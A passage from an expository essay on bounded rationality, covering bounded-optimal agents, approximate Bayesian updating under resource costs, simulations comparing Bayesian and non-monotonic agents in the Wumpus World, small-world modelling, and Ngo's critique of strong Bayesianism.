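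Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), made the idea precise. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action at once, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. An agent that eventually finds the best action isn't much better, since a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long to move. They therefore evaluate the whole program that the agent runs:

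best program = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that run on machine M

Here V is the value of what the agent achieves in environment E, after accounting for the time it spends thinking. An agent that runs the best program is bounded optimal. The machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one always meets this standard.

The best program may still occasionally produce incoherent beliefs. Thorstad describes two ways to judge them. We can say that a belief is rational if a rational process produced it, in which case rationality doesn't require coherence. Or we can say that the belief is irrational, but the agent could have avoided it only by reasoning wastefully.

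The best program is also not always a rough copy of the ideal agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two unbounded agents play a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines. If each machine's number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate.

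The standard also depends on the environment, E. If E is a single night with frost, the best program covers the trees without reasoning, but if E includes many kinds of weather, the best program has to respond to warnings. Someone has to decide how wide a range of environments to include, and Carr could ask what makes one choice correct, as she did about the limits.

### Thinking about how long to think

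If calculating takes time and effort, an agent should presumably work out whether a calculation is worth doing. But working that out is also a calculation, so the agent would have to decide whether that one was worth doing too, and so on without end. Including the time and effort of thinking in the decision problem doesn't remove the regress, because the larger problem is often harder to solve than the original.

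Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by not requiring the agent to optimise its own thinking. The agent runs its program, which may contain a simple rule for when to stop. For example, suppose an agent's method gives better answers with more time but needs a time limit set at the start, and the agent doesn't know when it will have to act. It can run the method with a limit of one second, then two, then four, and so on. When it has to act, the last completed run will have had more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore do as well as it would have on the original machine if it had known the deadline.

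Russell and Subramanian use schedules like this to construct programs that meet a weaker standard under any time pressure. On sufficiently complex problems, such a program must do as well as the best program, but it may run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

Someone or something still has to find the program. Testing every possible program is infeasible, even if the programs are short. Evolution, an engineer or a long period of learning may find a good one, which the agent can then use for many decisions without repeating the search. But the agent can rarely tell whether its program is the best, so bounded optimality gives little more practical guidance than the ideal does. Its advantage is that it never requires an agent to do what no program could do on that machine.

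### When the best program is Bayesian

Bounded optimality doesn't require the best program to use probabilities. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, for instance, learn to choose well without coherent probabilities. Thomas Icard's *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018) explores broad conditions under which approximately Bayesian agents would be rational given their limits, and illustrates the proposal with a measure of resource use inspired by thermodynamics.

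In a common model of this type, the agent has a habitual way of guessing and pays a price for departing from it. The cost is c times the relative entropy between the new and old guessing probabilities, which is a standard measure of how far apart they are. Suppose the agent's reward for guessing a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. A short calculation then shows that the agent should guess hypothesis h with a probability proportional to

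(habitual probability of h) × P(evidence | h)^(1/c)

If c is 1, this is Bayes' rule. For example, suppose a grower habitually guesses frost 20% of the time and then hears a warning. The warning has a probability of 0.75 before a frost and 0.125 otherwise.

| Price c | Best probability of guessing frost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.38 |

When the penalty for thinking is 1, the best program guesses frost 60% of the time, as if it drew one sample from the ideal agent's updated probabilities. It should change its guesses less than Bayes' rule requires when the penalty is higher, and more when it is lower. The reward is also rather artificial. The model shows that a limited agent can have good reason to follow Bayes' rule, but the circumstances may have to be very particular.

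### Whether closer is better

People often recommend coherence as something to approach even if nobody can reach it. According to *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal* (Dantas, 2023), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed in papers from 2017 and 2018 that as limited reasoners come closer to the ideal, their beliefs become more accurate and they become less vulnerable to sure losses.

In the example of the three neighbours, someone gives each of the three pairs a probability of 0.8 of making different choices, while the nearest coherent probabilities are 2/3 each. We can measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The person also pays 80 cents for a ticket on each proposition, which pays $1 if the proposition is true.

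| Probability for each pair | Guaranteed loss | Inaccuracy if two pairs differ | Inaccuracy if no pair differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $0.40 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| 0.73 | $0.20 | 0.68 | 1.61 |
| 0.67 | $0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Moving halfway to coherence removes half of the guaranteed loss and makes the person's beliefs more accurate whatever the neighbours do. So the person can get some of the benefits before becoming fully coherent.

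Some ways of becoming coherent can increase inaccuracy, however. If the person lowers only the first probability, to 0.4, and Ann and Ben do make different choices, the inaccuracy rises from 0.72 to 1.04. To get the benefits shown in the table, the person has to find the nearest coherent probabilities, and no fast general method can do this unless NP-hard problems are tractable. A method that always found them could also tell whether a list of probabilities was coherent, because the distance from the list to the nearest coherent probabilities is zero exactly when the list is coherent.

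The value of protection from a sure loss is also debatable. In *Against Conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989) compare it to insurance against a clever opponent who may not exist. An agent with incoherent odds loses for certain only if someone offers it the right combination of bets and it has to accept all of them. Giving up the insurance may even be profitable. Suppose a bookmaker thinks a proposition is 30% to 40% likely and offers even money on either side. Someone could exploit those odds by betting against the proposition, but almost all the customers want to bet on it, and the bookmaker can expect to earn an average of 20 to 40 cents from each $1 they bet.

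This shows that quoted odds can reasonably differ from degrees of belief. It is less effective against the accuracy argument, which doesn't involve an opponent.

Speed can also matter more than coherence. Dantas describes a 2013 simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven in which two agents watched coin tosses and tried to estimate the coin's bias. The first to give a correct estimate won a point, and an incorrect estimate gave the point to the opponent. One agent was Bayesian. The other gave extra weight to the hypothesis that best explained the tosses, which made it vulnerable to a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. The Bayesian agent always lost the game because the other agent settled on an answer sooner.

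### Two agents in a dangerous cave

Dantas ran simulations to test whether an agent that violates the Bayesian norms could do as well as one that follows them. He used a version of the Wumpus World, a test problem from AI research in which an agent has to find gold in a square cave and escape with it. The agent dies if it enters a room that contains a pit or a monster called the Wumpus. Rooms next to a pit have a breeze and rooms next to the Wumpus have a stench, but some breezes and stenches are false alarms.

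The Bayesian agent assigned each room a probability of containing a pit and a probability of containing the Wumpus, and updated these by conditionalisation. The other agent used a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can make a reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion. Its beliefs were all-or-nothing, and it could also lack a belief about a room. If it felt a breeze, it concluded that every neighbouring room contained a pit, except those it already believed had none.

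An agent scored 1,000 points for escaping with the gold and lost 1,000 for dying. Dantas scored its beliefs separately. If t is the total amount of truth in the agent's beliefs, f is the total amount of falsehood, and n is the number of questions about the cave, the two scores are

α = 1,000 × (t − f) / (t + f + 0.01)

β = 1,000 × (t − f) / n

The β score penalises an agent for leaving questions open, whereas α mostly measures how much of what the agent believes is true. Dantas averaged the results over up to 50,000 random caves for each setting. The table shows some of these averages, with each belief's error measured by its plain distance from the truth.

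| Setting | α: Bayesian, non-monotonic | β: Bayesian, non-monotonic | Practical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pits in 10% of rooms, 1% false alarms, 10 × 10 cave | 853, 857 | 852, 495 | About 360 for both |
| Pits in 10% of rooms, 50% false alarms, 6 × 6 cave | 775, 527 | 775, 86 | About 22 for both |
| Pits in all rooms but the entrance and those with the Wumpus or gold, 1% false alarms, 6 × 6 cave | 918, 978 | 918, 80 | 0 for both |

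The Bayesian agent was better at handling unreliable evidence. With 30% false alarms, its practical score was 94, compared with 78 for the non-monotonic agent. But when more than about 35% of the rooms had pits, the non-monotonic agent had the higher α score. Exploring was then so dangerous that neither agent could learn much. The Bayesian agent kept its middling probabilities about unexplored rooms, while the non-monotonic agent held no beliefs about them.

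Suppose an agent has ten true beliefs and knows only that the Wumpus is in one of three other rooms. If it holds no beliefs about those rooms, its α is about 999. If it gives each room a probability of 1/3, t rises by 1.67 and f by 1.33, so α falls to about 794. But β, calculated over all thirteen questions, rises from 769 to 795. The ranking therefore depends on whether it is better to hold no belief about a room or to give it an honest probability of 1/3. Dantas prefers α, partly because the Bayesian agent's extra beliefs brought it no practical advantage and partly because holding beliefs is a burden for agents with limited memory.

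The equal practical scores are weaker evidence against the ideal than they seem. The Bayesian agent valued a move by the chance of finding gold in that room minus the chance of dying there, whereas an ideal agent would also consider what it could learn from the move. On the other hand, the scores didn't include computing time. Including it would have favoured the non-monotonic agent, whose work grew only polynomially with the size of the cave, while the Bayesian agent's grew exponentially. Dantas attributes the Bayesian agent's poor α scores mainly to the requirement that it hold a probability for every proposition of interest, which real reasoners have little reason to accept.

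### Small worlds

Savage didn't expect anyone to have probabilities for everything. In his 1954 book, he wrote that taking "look before you leap" to its logical conclusion would mean planning one's whole life in advance, and that people can't even plan a picnic that way. He advised applying the theory only to small worlds, which are simplified state spaces that leave out most distinctions. The grower's four-state table is a small world.

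Coherence is easy in a small enough world. But Horvitz observed that the axioms don't specify which propositions to include in that world or how much detail to represent, and that choosing these is a large part of the work.

A detail left out of the small world can change which action is best. If covers protect the trees fully, covering the trees after a warning has an expected utility of −30, and leaving them uncovered has an expected utility of −60. Now suppose the wind tears the covers off on a fraction q of the frosty nights that follow a warning. Covering the trees then has an expected utility of −30 − 60q, so the grower should leave them uncovered when q is above one half. The grower has to think, at least briefly, about a larger world that includes the wind to know that the wind is safe to ignore.

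The trouble is worse when the truth lies outside the model. Suppose the grower considers two hypotheses equally likely, that frost comes on 20% of nights or on 60%, when in fact it comes on 40%. After 1,000 nights with 400 frosts, the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis are

(0.6/0.2)^400 × (0.4/0.8)^600

or about 17 billion to one. The grower has conditionalised correctly on a great deal of evidence and is almost certain of something false. The data do contain a warning, since 400 frosts would be an extraordinary result if the true rate were 60%. But conditionalisation only compares the hypotheses in the model, and the other one does even worse.

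Adding a third hypothesis, "something else", doesn't fix this by itself. To update its probability, the grower needs to know how probable 400 frosts would be if that hypothesis were true, and the axioms don't determine that number. As with Greco's proposal, the grower has to notice that the model is failing and build a new one, which is a separate skill from conditionalising.

Sometimes a crude method works better than a detailed model. Neyman notes that weather forecasts from large computer simulations do worse than historical averages beyond about ten days. Dantas quotes the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, who report that in a number of "large worlds", simple heuristics were more accurate than standard statistical methods with at least as much information. A simple rule has fewer quantities to estimate, so chance patterns in the data distort its predictions less.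 These cases show that doing more of the calculation in a flawed model can make a limited reasoner less accurate. They don't show that an ideal agent would lose to a rule of thumb, since an ideal agent with a suitable prior would allow for chance patterns.

### Ngo's case against strong Bayesianism

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo (2020) accepts Bayesian methods in statistics but argues against the stronger view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable reasoners. He compares the ideal to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a giant lookup table. If the table held the best response to every sequence of inputs for the next million years, Blockhead would act perfectly for that time, but studying it would teach us little about reasoning. An ideal Bayesian such as Solomonoff's predictor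 works out how every possible universe develops, and Ngo thinks this is also a different kind of activity from thinking.

Ngo also doubts that "be more like an ideal Bayesian" is useful advice. In a dialogue, a character called Alice takes it literally. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so she wonders how much time to spend thinking about evil demons. It has perfectly precise probabilities, so she wants to work hers out to more decimal places. It gains nothing by making predictions before it sees the data, so she considers giving that up too. Each time, her friend Bob tells her that the advice doesn't apply to people. Ngo thinks we can defend the remaining advice, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, without mentioning the ideal.

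One reader of the post compared the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, the theoretical engine with the greatest possible efficiency. The theory alone doesn't make a car more efficient, but a good engine designer knows it. Another reader pointed out that scientists constantly learn about finite systems from infinite limits, as when they treat a gas in thermodynamics as if it had infinitely many particles. A third answered that these limits sometimes mislead. For instance, the methods that multiply very large matrices in the fewest steps are useless at any practical size.

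Another reader gave an example from work on a spelling and grammar checker. After years of changes, nobody at the company remembered that the software was multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence. The reader noticed that two exponents in the formula differed for no good reason. This led to the discovery that some of the test data had got into the training data, and fixing this made the checker considerably better. The example is better evidence for the ideal's usefulness than a general analogy, although a careful engineer might have found the same mistake without the ideal.

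Ngo's critics also defended Bayesian models as useful fictions. One of them, who studies bargaining and conflict between agents, said the basic concepts of game theory would be hard to state without assigning beliefs and preferences to the players. Ngo accepted that such models work in simple cases but expected them to give little insight into complex reasoners.

The Carnot engine is a good comparison for small problems. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can't turn more than half of its heat into work, so its designer knows how much room there is for improvement. Psychologists could likewise measure how close people's judgements about two possible sources came to the ideal, because they could calculate what the ideal agent would do. When nobody can do that calculation, the ideal may still help someone find a mistake, as it did with the spelling checker, but they usually can't use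 it to work out how much better they could be doing.
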